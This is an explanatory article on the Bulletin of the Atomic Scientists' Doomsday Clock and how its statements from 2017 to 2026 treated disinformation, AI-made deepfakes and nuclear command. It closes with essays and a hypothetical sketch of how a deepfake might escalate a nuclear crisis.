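# The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on AI, disinformation and nuclear war

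## The Bulletin, its Doomsday Clock and how disinformation entered it

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit media organization in Chicago that publishes a website and a bimonthly magazine about man-made threats to human existence. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, founded it in 1945. It is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to a global catastrophe of its own making, which midnight represents. Each January a panel of experts announces the Clock's time and publishes a statement explaining it. For decades the statements covered nuclear weapons, and later climate change as well. Since 2017 they have also covered disinformation. The panel now argues that disinformation, increasingly driven by AI, makes nuclear war and other disasters harder to prevent.

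The founders had first tried to change how the United States would use the bomb. In June 1945 the physicists Leo Szilard and James Franck and several colleagues sent the secretary of war the Franck Report, which urged a public demonstration in an uninhabited area before any use against Japan. When that failed, they circulated a petition, which nearly 70 project employees signed, but it failed too. By September, as UChicago News recounts in *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, Szilard and others had set up the Bulletin to tell the public what science had made possible and what might follow from it.

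The Clock came two years later, when the newsletter was turning into a magazine and needed a cover. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew a clock with its hands at seven minutes to midnight, a time she chose partly because "it suited my eye," according to the Bulletin's online timeline, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The setting took on meaning in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight. The Bulletin has reset the Clock 27 times. Its furthest setting from midnight was 17 minutes, in 1991, as the Cold War ended, and its closest is the current 85 seconds, set in January 2026.

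### How the board sets the time

Rabinowitch set the Clock himself, after talking with scientists and policy experts, until his death in 1973. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over. In 2008 the directors split into a Governing Board, to oversee money and management, and a Science and Security Board, to set the Clock. The Science and Security Board now has 18 members under Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist. In 2024 its members included a retired Air Force general, a Stanford microbiologist, several climate scientists, a former White House arms control official and Herb Lin, a Stanford researcher who studies cyber operations and information warfare. The members meet twice a year and consult colleagues in their fields. They also consult the Board of Sponsors, a separate body that has eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*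 (2026).

Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, told The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that the members judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years and express that judgment as a time, rather than computing a number from data. The Bulletin calls the Clock a metaphor in the FAQ on its 2026 Clock page. A reader can therefore rank the settings, with 85 seconds worse than 89, but the four-second difference doesn't measure a probability or any other quantity. The board can also use the size of a move to convey a message. In the Bulletin's *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), the board explained that it had moved the Clock by less than a full minute for the first time because Donald Trump had been president for only a matter of days.

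The Clock is set without a formula, so nobody can calculate how much disinformation contributed to a given setting. The only evidence is the reasoning in the Clock statement, a consensus text that does not show disagreements within the board. In the introduction to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019), Bronson thanked the editor in chief, John Mecklin, for helping to blend the members' differing views into a unified statement. The board also serves as the magazine's editorial advisory board, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board* page. Agreement between a Clock statement and a Bulletin essay, for example about deepfakes, should therefore count for somewhat less than agreement between independent sources.

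The Clock also responds slowly. It did not move between 1960 and 1963, a period that includes the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The board chose not to move it when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because, Bronson told The Walrus, members had already counted the rising tension in their previous decision. The board says it focuses on long-term trends. That makes the Clock fairly well suited to tracking a gradual decay in public information, but much less suited to reflecting a forged video that does its damage in an afternoon.

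### From nuclear war to disruptive technologies

For sixty years the Clock tracked nuclear danger and little else. The Bulletin moved the hand forward in response to tests and new arsenals and back in response to treaties. It hinted at a broader scope in 1980, when it cited a "spreading trend toward irrationality" in the conduct of states and peoples as one reason for moving the hand. The board formally broadened the Clock in 2007 to also take account of climate change, the life sciences and other emerging technologies.

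According to the Bulletin's timeline, climate change, biology and technology all became part of the Clock's scope in 2007, although people often say that biology and technology were added some years after climate change. The common account is partly right, because the published reasons for moving the Clock from seven minutes to five that year were mostly nuclear (North Korea's first test, worries about Iran, and American and Russian forces ready to attack within minutes), along with climate change. Biology and computing took longer to receive much attention.

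Kennette Benedict, who became executive director in 2005, was behind the change. In *The recent past and foreseeable future of the Bulletin*, an interview with Mecklin (2025), Benedict recalls that public attention had drifted from nuclear weapons to terrorism and the organization was short of money. Communications staff at the MacArthur Foundation, Benedict's previous employer, thought the Clock was a magnificent way of reaching people. Benedict wanted to use it more often and for more threats, but some board members objected that this would dilute the mission. Benedict defended the plan with precedents from the Bulletin's history. Rabinowitch had written that the founders expected other dangerous inventions to follow the bomb out of the "Pandora's box of modern science," and the magazine had run a cover story on global warming in 1978.

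AI entered the Bulletin's work through its magazine. When Mecklin arrived in 2011, the Bulletin covered nuclear issues, climate and biosecurity. Biosecurity later became "disruptive technologies," which Mecklin saw as an opening to cover AI, an interest of his since about 2006. The early AI articles dealt with the ethics of the technology, and the magazine later became a home for writers who feared that a superintelligence might escape human control. Little of this coverage concerned fake news, and disinformation became a factor in the Clock separately, through the politics of 2016.

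### What false information can do to a nuclear decision

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is false content that people spread without meaning to deceive. In introducing the 2017 statement, Bronson cited a 2016 episode in which a Pakistani minister responded to a fabricated news story about Israel with a tweet advertising Pakistan's own nuclear strength. The story was disinformation. Anyone who believed it and passed it along was spreading misinformation, and a nuclear-armed government can act on either.

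Information warfare is the organized use of such material against an opponent or a population. The board calls its modern form "cyber-enabled information warfare," the use of the internet and social media to deceive, divide or confuse people or their leaders. The board's first example was the campaign around the 2016 US election, which combined hacked emails with online deception and which US intelligence agencies attributed to Russia. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. In March 2022, a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms.

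Governments survive most false reports because they have time to check them, but nuclear decisions may not allow that time. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine close to shore can take much less. Once officers have detected a launch, checked it and reached the head of state, only minutes remain. In 1998, by the Bulletin's count, the two countries together kept some 7,000 warheads ready to fire at each other within 15 minutes. Very few people take part in the decision to fire. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. A false report might therefore lead to nuclear war if only one person and a few advisers believed it, whereas a whole parliament would have to believe it to start an ordinary war.

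The standard illustration is the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983. Shortly after midnight, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a malfunction. He later said that he distrusted the new system and doubted the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The false alarm was more dangerous because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1 and the two governments were barely speaking. The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, so it cannot have influenced the Bulletin's decision to move the Clock to three minutes to midnight in 1984.

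The Bulletin's timeline includes a similar incident from January 1995, when the Russian military mistook a US-Norwegian scientific rocket for a nuclear missile and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to launch an attack on the United States.

In one case a reflection set off a satellite warning, and in the other a radar crew misread a rocket. Nobody was trying to deceive Moscow either time. The two alarms are good evidence that false information can travel far up a nuclear chain of command, and that the outcome may then depend on whether somebody doubts it. They are weaker evidence about disinformation, because anyone trying to produce the same effect would have to get a forgery into closely guarded military channels or persuade leaders to trust something from outside them.

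### The statements of 2017 to 2019

When disinformation first entered the Clock statements, the board mostly worried that it would gradually worsen policy, rather than that it would cause a false alarm. In January 2017 the board moved the hand from three minutes to midnight to two and a half, mainly because of its usual concerns about stalled arms control and insufficient action on climate change, together with Trump's remarks on both subjects. But it also wrote that wavering public confidence in democratic institutions affects its decisions, and it named the "cyber offensives and deception campaigns" around the US election among the things that had made the world more dangerous. The board reasoned that democracies need an informed electorate to settle policy on nuclear weapons and climate change, and that policy gets worse when fake news and hacked emails leave voters badly informed.

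The Pakistani minister's tweet is a different and more alarming kind of example, because a false story directly influenced a nuclear-armed government. But it appears in Bronson's introduction, not in the board's analysis, and Bronson reported no consequences of the story beyond the tweet.

A year later the Clock moved to two minutes to midnight, where it had stood in 1953, at the time of the first hydrogen bombs. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), Bronson wrote that the nuclear landscape was the central concern, and much of the text is about North Korea's weapons tests. But disinformation got more attention than before. The board was "deeply concerned" about a loss of public trust in political institutions, the media, science and "facts themselves," which it blamed partly on the abuse of information technology. It criticized Facebook and Google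 for being slow to protect people from manipulation, and asked governments to agree on protocols that would discourage and penalize the misuse of information technology to undermine public trust.

The 2019 statement went much further. Its opening paragraph named two existential threats, nuclear weapons and climate change, and said that the growing use of information warfare had made both worse over the previous year. The board admitted that states have always used propaganda, but argued that a big enough change in quantity becomes a change in kind. It said the internet had increased the volume and speed of information by orders of magnitude and given almost anyone cheap, largely anonymous access to audiences abroad. A propagandist could now reach a whole population and still tailor messages to small groups within it. Much of the board's anger was directed at national leaders who lied to their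 own citizens and dismissed unwelcome reporting as fake news.

From there the argument is short. Societies can manage nuclear weapons and carbon emissions only if they can reason together from facts. Information warfare replaces that kind of discussion with, in the board's words, "fantasy and rage." So it raises the danger from both threats without launching or emitting anything. (The board would later call this a threat multiplier.)

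The board supported this claim fairly well for climate change but only thinly for nuclear weapons. The statement quotes Trump dismissing the National Climate Assessment, a report by the government's own agencies, with the words "I don't believe it," and it is easy to see how organized denial delays action. The nuclear section lists five bad developments of 2018: the US withdrawal from the Iran deal, the announced withdrawal from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the unresolved North Korean problem, the modernization of arsenals, and doctrines that gave nuclear weapons a larger role. The board did not trace any of them to disinformation. The claim may still be true, since a public that cannot agree on facts is presumably less able to protect arms control treaties, but in 2019 the board made it only as a general argument about how democracies work.

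The Clock stayed at two minutes to midnight. The board called the situation a "new abnormal" and insisted that nobody should take the unchanged time as a sign of stability. The calmer tone between Washington and Pyongyang, which the board welcomed, may have offset the other dangers, though the statement does not describe the decision as a trade-off. Because the board sets the time by judgment, it can leave the Clock unchanged even in a year when it thinks a major danger has grown.

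The board still treated AI and information warfare as separate subjects, and connected them only in later statements. In all three years, its main worry about AI was autonomous weapons that could make "kill" decisions without human supervision. The 2019 statement discussed AI several paragraphs after information warfare.

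## Disinformation and AI in the Clock statements, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020 the Science and Security Board set the Clock at 100 seconds to midnight, down from two minutes, and began giving the time in seconds. Disinformation appears in that year's statement and in all six since. The board covered AI less consistently, discussing it as a military technology in 2020, leaving it out in 2021, and not explicitly connecting it with disinformation until 2024. The next setting is due in January 2027.

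| Year | Setting | Main reason the board gave | On disinformation | On AI | Remedy for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Leaders were dismantling the agreements and institutions that manage nuclear and climate risk | A "threat multiplier"; deepfakes could cause misunderstandings that lead to war | Autonomous weapons; AI in military command systems | Talks on norms against the misuse of science; attention to how information technology damages public trust |
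| 2021 | 100 seconds | Bad nuclear, climate and disinformation trends, offset by the policies of a new US president | "At the very least" a threat multiplier; could lead to nuclear war in a crisis | Nothing | Governments, technology firms, academics and media should find ways to combat it together |
| 2022 | 100 seconds | A "mixed threat environment" | Makes all the other threats worse | Surveillance of Uyghurs in China | Nearly the same as in 2021 |
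| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mainly the war in Ukraine | Russian falsehoods about Ukrainian weapons; some good news from elections | Nothing in the technology section | None specific |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | Danger remained at an unprecedented level | Could keep the world from dealing with nuclear risks, pandemics and climate change | Could magnify disinformation; must not control nuclear weapons | US, Chinese and Russian talks on every threat; wider global governance of AI |
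| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders failed to change course | A threat multiplier again | Makes falsehoods easier to spread and harder to detect; growing military use | US, Chinese and Russian talks on every threat |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | "Failure of leadership" | Undermines fact-based public discussion | Could "supercharge" disinformation; could help design pathogens; risky in nuclear command | Talks on AI in nuclear command; nothing on disinformation in the main list |

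### Threats and threat multipliers

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) kept the two existential dangers from 2019 and now called cyber-enabled information warfare a "threat multiplier" that compounds both. A threat multiplier makes other dangers more likely or harder to manage, whether or not it is a catastrophe itself. A threat in itself could cause the catastrophe even if every other danger disappeared. If disinformation is only a multiplier, a world with no nuclear weapons, climate change or dangerous pathogens would be far from catastrophe even if people still lied to each other on a huge scale.

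Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and disinformation raises it by half, to 1.5%. Over ten years, the chance goes from just under 10% to about 14%. Disinformation's contribution depends on the underlying risk. If arms control cut that risk to 0.2% a year, the same multiplier would add only 0.1 percentage points a year, whereas a threat in itself would add as much risk as before, however safe the weapons were.

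If an expert arrived at the 1% by looking at the world as it is, propaganda included, the figure already reflects disinformation, and raising it to 1.5% counts the effect twice. The risk without disinformation would then be 1% divided by 1.5, or about 0.67%, and disinformation would account for the remaining third of a percentage point. The board could easily count disinformation twice, because its nuclear experts judge the state of arms control, which the board itself says has decayed partly because of disinformation.

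Herb Lin, a member of the board, had gone further in 2019. His essay for the magazine, *The existential threat from cyber-enabled information warfare*, argued that information warfare had become an existential threat in its own right, not just a multiplier of other threats. Lin feared a worldwide breakdown in which reason and truth no longer guide public life and democratic self-government loses its basis. In the Bulletin's *At doom's doorstep* (2022), Lin again raised the problem, blaming technology for an environment in which "no conceivable evidence or rational argument can persuade true believers."

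Whether Lin is right depends mostly on what "existential" means. Lin means the end of the kind of civilization that governs itself by evidence, which large numbers of people could survive. The board has usually used a stricter definition. In the Bulletin's *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021), it noted that COVID-19 had killed 1.7 million people in 2020 but declined to call the pandemic an existential threat, because the disease would not obliterate civilization. By that standard, disinformation alone would not be an existential threat either.

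But the board has not used its terms consistently. In 2021 it called a dysfunctional information ecosystem a threat multiplier "at the very least," which leaves room for Lin's view. *A moment of historic danger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) ends by listing the corruption of the information ecosystem alongside nuclear weapons and climate change as one of several threats that matter "singularly and as they interact." In the press release for the same announcement, Starkey (2024) kept to the earlier reasoning, writing that AI-magnified disinformation could make "the larger existential challenges" harder to solve. The board returned to "threat multiplier" in 2025. In 2026 it gave a similar label, "threat accelerant," to the rise of autocracy, but added that autocracy is not in itself an existential threat. These changes probably reflect drafting by committee more than a change of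 mind, since in all seven years the board's reasoning about disinformation concerns how it worsens other dangers.

### The slow route and the fast route

Disinformation could raise the risk of nuclear war in two ways, which the board has never clearly separated. It could gradually weaken a society's ability to deal with danger, without anyone being able to trace the harm to a particular lie. This was the board's main concern from 2017 to 2019. A false claim could also mislead leaders during a crisis and cause them to escalate.

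The board described both routes in 2020. It wrote that falsehoods created with deepfakes could increase the chance of misunderstandings or provocations that lead to war (the fast route), or confuse the public so much that nobody acts on serious problems (the slow route). It also called deepfake recordings "essentially undetectable as false," which was an exaggeration because most of them had visible flaws at the time.

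A year later the board described the fast route more starkly. It wrote that unchecked disinformation could have drastic consequences in a nuclear crisis, "perhaps leading to a nuclear war that ends world civilization." The sentence appears between remarks about COVID-19 and climate policy, and the board did not explain how disinformation could lead to war or name any country, channel or past incident.

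The main statements from 2022 to 2026 describe only the slow route, as do the technology sections of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026. The omission of the fast route is odd, because forged video became far more convincing over the same period. If a deepfake could plausibly have misled a head of state in 2020, one made in 2026 could do so more easily.

The board's best evidence for the slow route came from the pandemic. False claims about cures, masks and the seriousness of the disease had led people to reject medical advice, and the board concluded that "online lying literally killed." This is decent evidence that false beliefs can wreck policies that need millions of people to cooperate, such as vaccination and, to a large extent, climate policy. Nuclear policy involves far fewer people, and governments often abandon treaties for ordinary reasons that don't depend on online disinformation. The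 United States, for example, left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022), the board argued that lies about the 2020 election threatened future US elections, and so American democracy, and so the country's ability to lead global efforts against existential risk. Each step is plausible. But the board also reported that the United States had extended New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, and had rejoined the Paris climate agreement. It did both while, by the board's account, large fractions of Congress and the public denied that Joe Biden had legitimately won. So a government can still make sensible agreements in a badly misinformed country, at least for a while.

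The board had blamed false conspiracy theories about a stolen election for the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. In 2022 it added that the rioters had nearly captured Vice President Mike Pence and the backup "nuclear football," the equipment that travels with the vice president for ordering a nuclear launch. The episode fits neither route very well, since nobody in the chain of command believed a falsehood. The board did not suggest that the rioters could have launched anything, and they could not have done so without the codes.

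In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A time of unprecedented danger* (2023), the board treated false statements as evidence about the people making them. Russia had accused Ukraine of planning to use radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The board worried that the stream of stories about Ukrainian bioweapons laboratories meant that Russia "itself may be thinking of deploying such weapons," presumably with the accusations as a pretext. The danger exists even if no one in Kyiv or Washington believes the lie, because officials there still have to work out what it implies about Moscow's plans.

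### AI that spreads falsehoods and AI in nuclear command

The board has two different worries about AI and nuclear war. People can use AI to produce and spread falsehoods, and militaries can build it into nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. AI in a command system could contribute to a disaster without anyone lying, if the software misread sensor data or an officer trusted a recommendation that nobody could explain.

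The board's first concern about AI was its use in military command and control. In 2020 it wrote that militaries were already using AI for this purpose, that such systems were vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and that humans must keep firm control of nuclear weapons. Its passage on deepfakes did not mention AI, although deepfakes are made with AI. The board left AI out in 2021 and brought it back in 2022 only as a surveillance tool, in connection with facial recognition systems that China had tested on Uyghurs. AI is absent again from the technology section of the 2023 statement, which the Bulletin also published in Russian as *Время беспрецедентной опасности* (2023), although ChatGPT had come out less than two months earlier.

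By January 2024, AI had its own heading in the main statement. The board wrote that AI had "great potential to magnify disinformation" and that this could help prevent the world from dealing with nuclear risks, pandemics and climate change. The board gave three recent examples of disinformation and manipulation in that year's Bulletin section on disruptive technologies. US prosecutors had charged 34 Chinese police officers with using thousands of fake social media accounts to harass dissidents. Russia was running websites that impersonated news organizations. Twitter had largely given up trying to limit impersonation and conspiracy theories after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. The board did not attribute any of the three specifically to AI, and none of them requires it, so the link between AI and disinformation was mostly a forecast in 2024.

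In the same section, the board wrote that if somebody connected a nuclear launch button to ChatGPT, the existential threat would come from the nuclear weapons, "not AI." AI can pose a physical threat only if it is linked to something that can change the physical world. Similarly, disinformation can start a war only through people who believe it and have weapons. This is a good argument for calling disinformation a multiplier, but it is hard to reconcile with the list of threats at the end of that year's main statement.

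The board has since grown more confident about AI's effect on public information. In 2024 it wrote that AI-enabled corruption of the information environment "may be an important factor" in preventing action on major threats. In 2026 it wrote, in its section on disruptive technologies, that such distortion "will likely remain an important obstacle." By then it could cite actual uses of AI. President Trump had distributed AI-generated videos promoting the "medbed," a miracle treatment from a conspiracy theory, and Russia and China had used deepfakes in their own campaigns. In each case the government of a nuclear-armed state spread falsehoods made with AI, but the medbed videos were about health care, and the board did not trace an effect on any nuclear decision.

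In 2026 the board reported that the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, had promised that a human would always make the final decision but thought AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board warned that heavy dependence on "black-box systems" could still be dangerous. Keeping a human in charge helps guard against faulty software but does much less against a deepfake, which is meant to fool that human. Software that summarizes intelligence for commanders could also take in a forged video, but the board discussed command systems and deepfakes in separate paragraphs and did not consider that case.

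### Whether disinformation has ever moved the Clock

The board has not given disinformation as the main reason for any setting in these years. It came closest in 2020. The board said it moved the hand because leaders were dismantling the means they had used to manage the nuclear and climate dangers. Disinformation was an indirect cause, since the board named a "corrupted and manipulated media environment" among the reasons institutions had failed. The press release, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *IT IS NOW 100 SECONDS TO MIDNIGHT* (2020), gave it a bigger role. Its subheading listed "Cyber-Enabled Disinformation Campaigns" with the nuclear threat and climate inaction as reasons for the move. The full statement is the better guide to the board's reasoning, and the board did not blame disinformation in it for the loss of any particular treaty.

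The board left the Clock unchanged in 2021, but wrote that the year's events in the nuclear, climate and disinformation arenas, considered by themselves, "might justify moving the clock closer to midnight." It was therefore willing to count disinformation towards a move, together with the other two dangers. It held back because Biden's election had improved the prospects for climate policy and arms control, which was enough to offset all three.

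In 2023 the board attributed the Clock's ten-second move "largely (though not exclusively)" to the war in Ukraine. The subheading of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) mentions state-sponsored disinformation, but among the things the board "also" cited. Some of that year's news about disinformation was good. American voters had mostly rejected candidates who denied the 2020 result, and Emmanuel Macron had beaten the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen in France. Disinformation probably didn't account for much of the move.

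The board gave broader reasons for the two latest moves. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (2025), it said that leaders and their societies had "failed to do what is needed to change course." In 2026 it blamed a failure of leadership as the major powers became more aggressive and nationalistic. The subheading of the 2026 press release (Starkey, 2026) lists AI, the expiry of New START, climate records and biosecurity, but not disinformation. Disinformation has probably contributed to some of the settings from 2020 to 2026, most of all in 2020, but there is no sign that it decided any of them.

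### Remedies

The board's proposals for dealing with disinformation have become less substantial as its warnings about AI have grown. In 2020 it called for international talks on norms to "discourage and penalize the misuse of science," and for attention to the ways information technology undermines public trust. In 2021, and again in 2022 in almost the same words, it asked governments, technology firms, academics and media organizations to cooperate on "practical and ethical ways" to combat false information online, but it did not specify any.

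The 2023 statement describes one failed remedy for disinformation and proposes none of its own. The US Department of Homeland Security had proposed a Disinformation Governance Board but withdrew it after a campaign that the Science and Security Board considered misleading. In 2024 the Science and Security Board recommended that the United States, China and Russia begin serious talks about all the threats it had listed. It repeated the request at the end of its 2025 statement, reprinted in Countercurrents' *Closer than ever* (2025). Such talks might help with arms control, but they look less promising for disinformation because the board accuses Russia and China of spreading it.

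In the Bulletin's main 2026 statement, the board warned that AI could supercharge disinformation, but none of its four recommendations deals with the problem. They cover nuclear arms control, biological threats, renewable energy and the military use of AI, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems." The technology section does call for "appropriate governance of AI and social media platforms," but it doesn't specify what that governance should be. Space partly explains the omission. The board had made 13 recommendations in 2022. With only four in 2026, it gave roughly one to each area of risk and used the technology recommendation for command systems. The board may also have seen little chance of success, since it complained that platforms were cutting back on moderation and that they feared retaliation from politicians, and the American president, whom it would have had to persuade,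 was sharing fake videos.

Some of the board's nuclear proposals would do more to prevent a false report from triggering a nuclear launch than anything it has written about the internet. In 2020 it urged the United States and Russia to discuss lowering the alert status of their arsenals, which would give leaders more time to check a report. In 2021 and 2022 it asked Biden to end the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, which would mean that a falsehood had to convince more than one person. In 2023 it suggested regular high-level contacts between the American and Russian militaries, through which either side could ask whether an alarming video was real. The board made these proposals for general nuclear safety and did not connect them with disinformation.

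## How a deepfake might escalate a nuclear crisis

In 2021 the Science and Security Board wrote that unchecked disinformation might lead to nuclear war, but it never described the steps. Writers in the Bulletin's magazine have tried to describe them, mainly in the March 2026 issue, which is devoted to disinformation. The essays give their authors' views, and the board does not endorse them by publishing its yearly statement alongside them. Herb Lin, who wrote the issue's main essay on nuclear war, had left the board by then (Drollette, 2026, *Introduction*). A second article, by Polina Sinovets, covers a nuclear scare in Ukraine in 2022. Other pieces deal with health misinformation and conspiracy theories.

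Lin's essay in the Bulletin, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, starts from the older idea that a corrupted information environment raises nuclear risk. For Lin, corruption includes lies, provocative content, true but misleading information, and material that merely uses up people's attention. Lin argues that large language models can produce such content in enormous volumes, and that many more people can now produce it because the models take little expertise to use.

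In a passage that also appears in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, Lin writes that propagandists could affect a nuclear decision by tailoring fakes to the weak points of nuclear command and warning systems. The fakes then shape early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence." Lin worries about the number of fakes as much as their realism, because deepfakes, invented eyewitnesses and altered satellite data give analysts many plausible leads to check and less time for each.

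The Bulletin's *'Artificial Escalation'* (2023), an essay accompanying a short film about an accidental war between the United States and China, warns that automation could erode the trustworthy channels that rivals have usually kept open even while spreading propaganda. Also in the Bulletin, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI could help start a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots and flooding them with information. Dumbacher's *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), an essay for Foreign Affairs, describes in more detail how a fake might reach an American president.

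### The steps from a fake to a crisis

None of these writers sets out a formal argument, but their claims fit together roughly like this:

1. Almost anyone can make a convincing fake cheaply and quickly.
2. In a crisis, the fake reaches leaders, their analysts or an angry public.
3. Nobody disproves it in time.
4. A government takes a military step because of it.
5. The other side responds in kind.

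According to a newsletter from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Lin applies the idea to three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, one between the United States and North Korea, and one in Europe that begins with a NATO exercise. Armed forces in all three places already watch each other closely, so a forger could use a fake to change what a real event seems to mean and would not have to invent a war.

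In a hypothetical crisis, China is holding live-fire exercises around Taiwan, and American satellites detect the missile launches. A video appears to show one missile hitting a Taiwanese warship. Dozens of fabricated eyewitness accounts and an altered satellite image follow. Analysts in Washington suspect the video is fake, but they can't yet say where every missile landed, so they send it up the chain with a caveat. The president has already seen it on a phone, without the caveat, and senators are demanding a response. Taiwan's navy denies the attack an hour later, but by then the president has sent bombers to the region as a precaution. Chinese commanders may not know about the video, or may not believe that it fooled anyone. They think the bombers are preparing to strike their missiles, so they move nuclear launchers out of their garrisons, and American satellites photograph the launchers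 leaving.

By this point, each government is reacting to something the other has actually done, so proving the video false would not bring the launchers back to base.

The early steps of such a story are realistic. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reported that during one Chinese military drill, someone circulated an AI-made video that attributed invented statements to a retired Taiwanese general who often appeared on talk shows. The later steps are conjecture, and the argument depends on all of them. If convincing fakes are certain to appear and each of the other four steps follows one time in five, a given fake has a 1 in 625 chance of setting off mutual escalation. A hundred independent fakes would have about a 15% chance of doing so at least once, so Lin is right to care about volume. But the fakes would not be independent, because officials who have caught several in a week will presumably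 be more suspicious of the next one.

### Detecting and disproving a fake

Few people now dispute that convincing fakes are cheap to make. Byman, Gao and colleagues warned in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any party to a conflict could generate realistic audio and video of its opponent's leaders. Lyu writes in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025* (2026) that synthetic faces, voices and full-body performances improved far more during 2025 than many experts had expected.

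In 2020 the board called deepfakes "essentially undetectable as false," which is now close to the truth for somebody watching a clip on a phone. Lyu, who researches deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, writes that "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate." Specialists with forensic software do better, but they are struggling too. The human rights group WITNESS leads a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (2025) reports that the force saw suspected AI videos increase sharply in 2025 after Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2, and that detection is not keeping up with the longer, more coherent scenes these models produce.

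But people can often disprove a video without analyzing it. The person shown can usually say that it is false, and so can anyone at the site of a supposed attack. Zelensky answered the 2022 surrender video the same day with a genuine one. In 2023 a fake broadcast convinced some Russians that Vladimir Putin had declared a full mobilization, and the Kremlin denied it within hours.

Whether exposing a fake within hours is fast enough depends on the decision. A leader who believes missiles are on the way has minutes to decide. A leader deciding whether to move bombers or call up reserves usually has a day or more, but may feel pressure from an angry public to act sooner. Fakes have most of their effect early. A forensics expert told Scientific American that a 48-hour deadline for removing abusive images was ridiculous because "everything happens in the first 90 seconds" on the internet.

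Another approach is to authenticate real footage rather than detect fakes. The Bulletin essay *What happens when seeing is no longer believing* (2025) suggests relying on reputation, supported by modern technology. In one such system, called content provenance, a camera attaches a cryptographic signature to a recording so that anyone can later check whether the file has been altered. This would help a government prove that its announcements are genuine, but it would be much less useful for phone videos from a battlefield, because most real ones also lack signatures.

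### Sensors, hotlines and skeptical leaders

The best reason to doubt the argument is that nuclear powers detect missile attacks with satellites and radars, not through the internet. Satellites pick up the heat of a launch and radars then track the missile, and a video on social media cannot change their readings. To fake an attack convincingly, an enemy would have to break into military systems, which is much harder than making a deepfake.

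Dumbacher replies that American officials do not rely on sensors alone to verify a warning. They may also check foreign leaders' recent statements, news reports and social media for context. Sensors can show that a missile has taken off, but not what the people who launched it intend. In Dumbacher's two examples, an American leader who has watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an assault on an ally. This is a much more plausible danger than a forged video starting a nuclear war when nothing else is happening.

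AI within the warning system could make matters worse. American early-warning systems are already partly automated, and the United States is modernizing its nuclear command systems (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). AI could help officers process and verify warnings. But according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, it could also give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. On a Lawfare podcast, Joshua Keating asked what having a human in the loop means if AI supplies all of that human's information. Dumbacher would keep AI out of early warning altogether, partly because there have been no real nuclear attacks since 1945 to train it on. Dumbacher would also have national security officials consider only verified, unaltered data on crisis calls.

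Leaders can also call each other. The United States and Russia have a hotline, though Dumbacher writes that the United States and China do not. The American and Chinese defense ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China declined a call in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A call is most useful when both governments want to avoid war and one of them is confused. If the American president already suspects an attack, a Chinese denial proves little, since a real attacker would deny it too.

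Dumbacher points out that President Trump looks at deepfakes on a phone and sometimes reposts them, and that policymakers may believe their own devices over an intelligence assessment. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) states that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including those of nuclear powers, but it does not connect any of these deceptions with a military decision. Some leaders will surely stop trusting public footage, but a president who assumes that every video is fake may dismiss a genuine message from an opponent who is trying to back down.

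A leader who falls for a fake does not have to escalate. The United States would still have nuclear forces after being hit, and its policy allows a president to wait until a weapon has landed before responding. Dumbacher therefore argues that accuracy should take precedence over speed, and suggests giving intelligence officers a fixed period to validate information before a first strike. But the AI Frontiers essay argues that leaders under pressure tend to lock in on the first ideas they hear, and cites the Cuban missile crisis, when many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days. New maneuvering missiles may also leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide, down from between 15 and 30.

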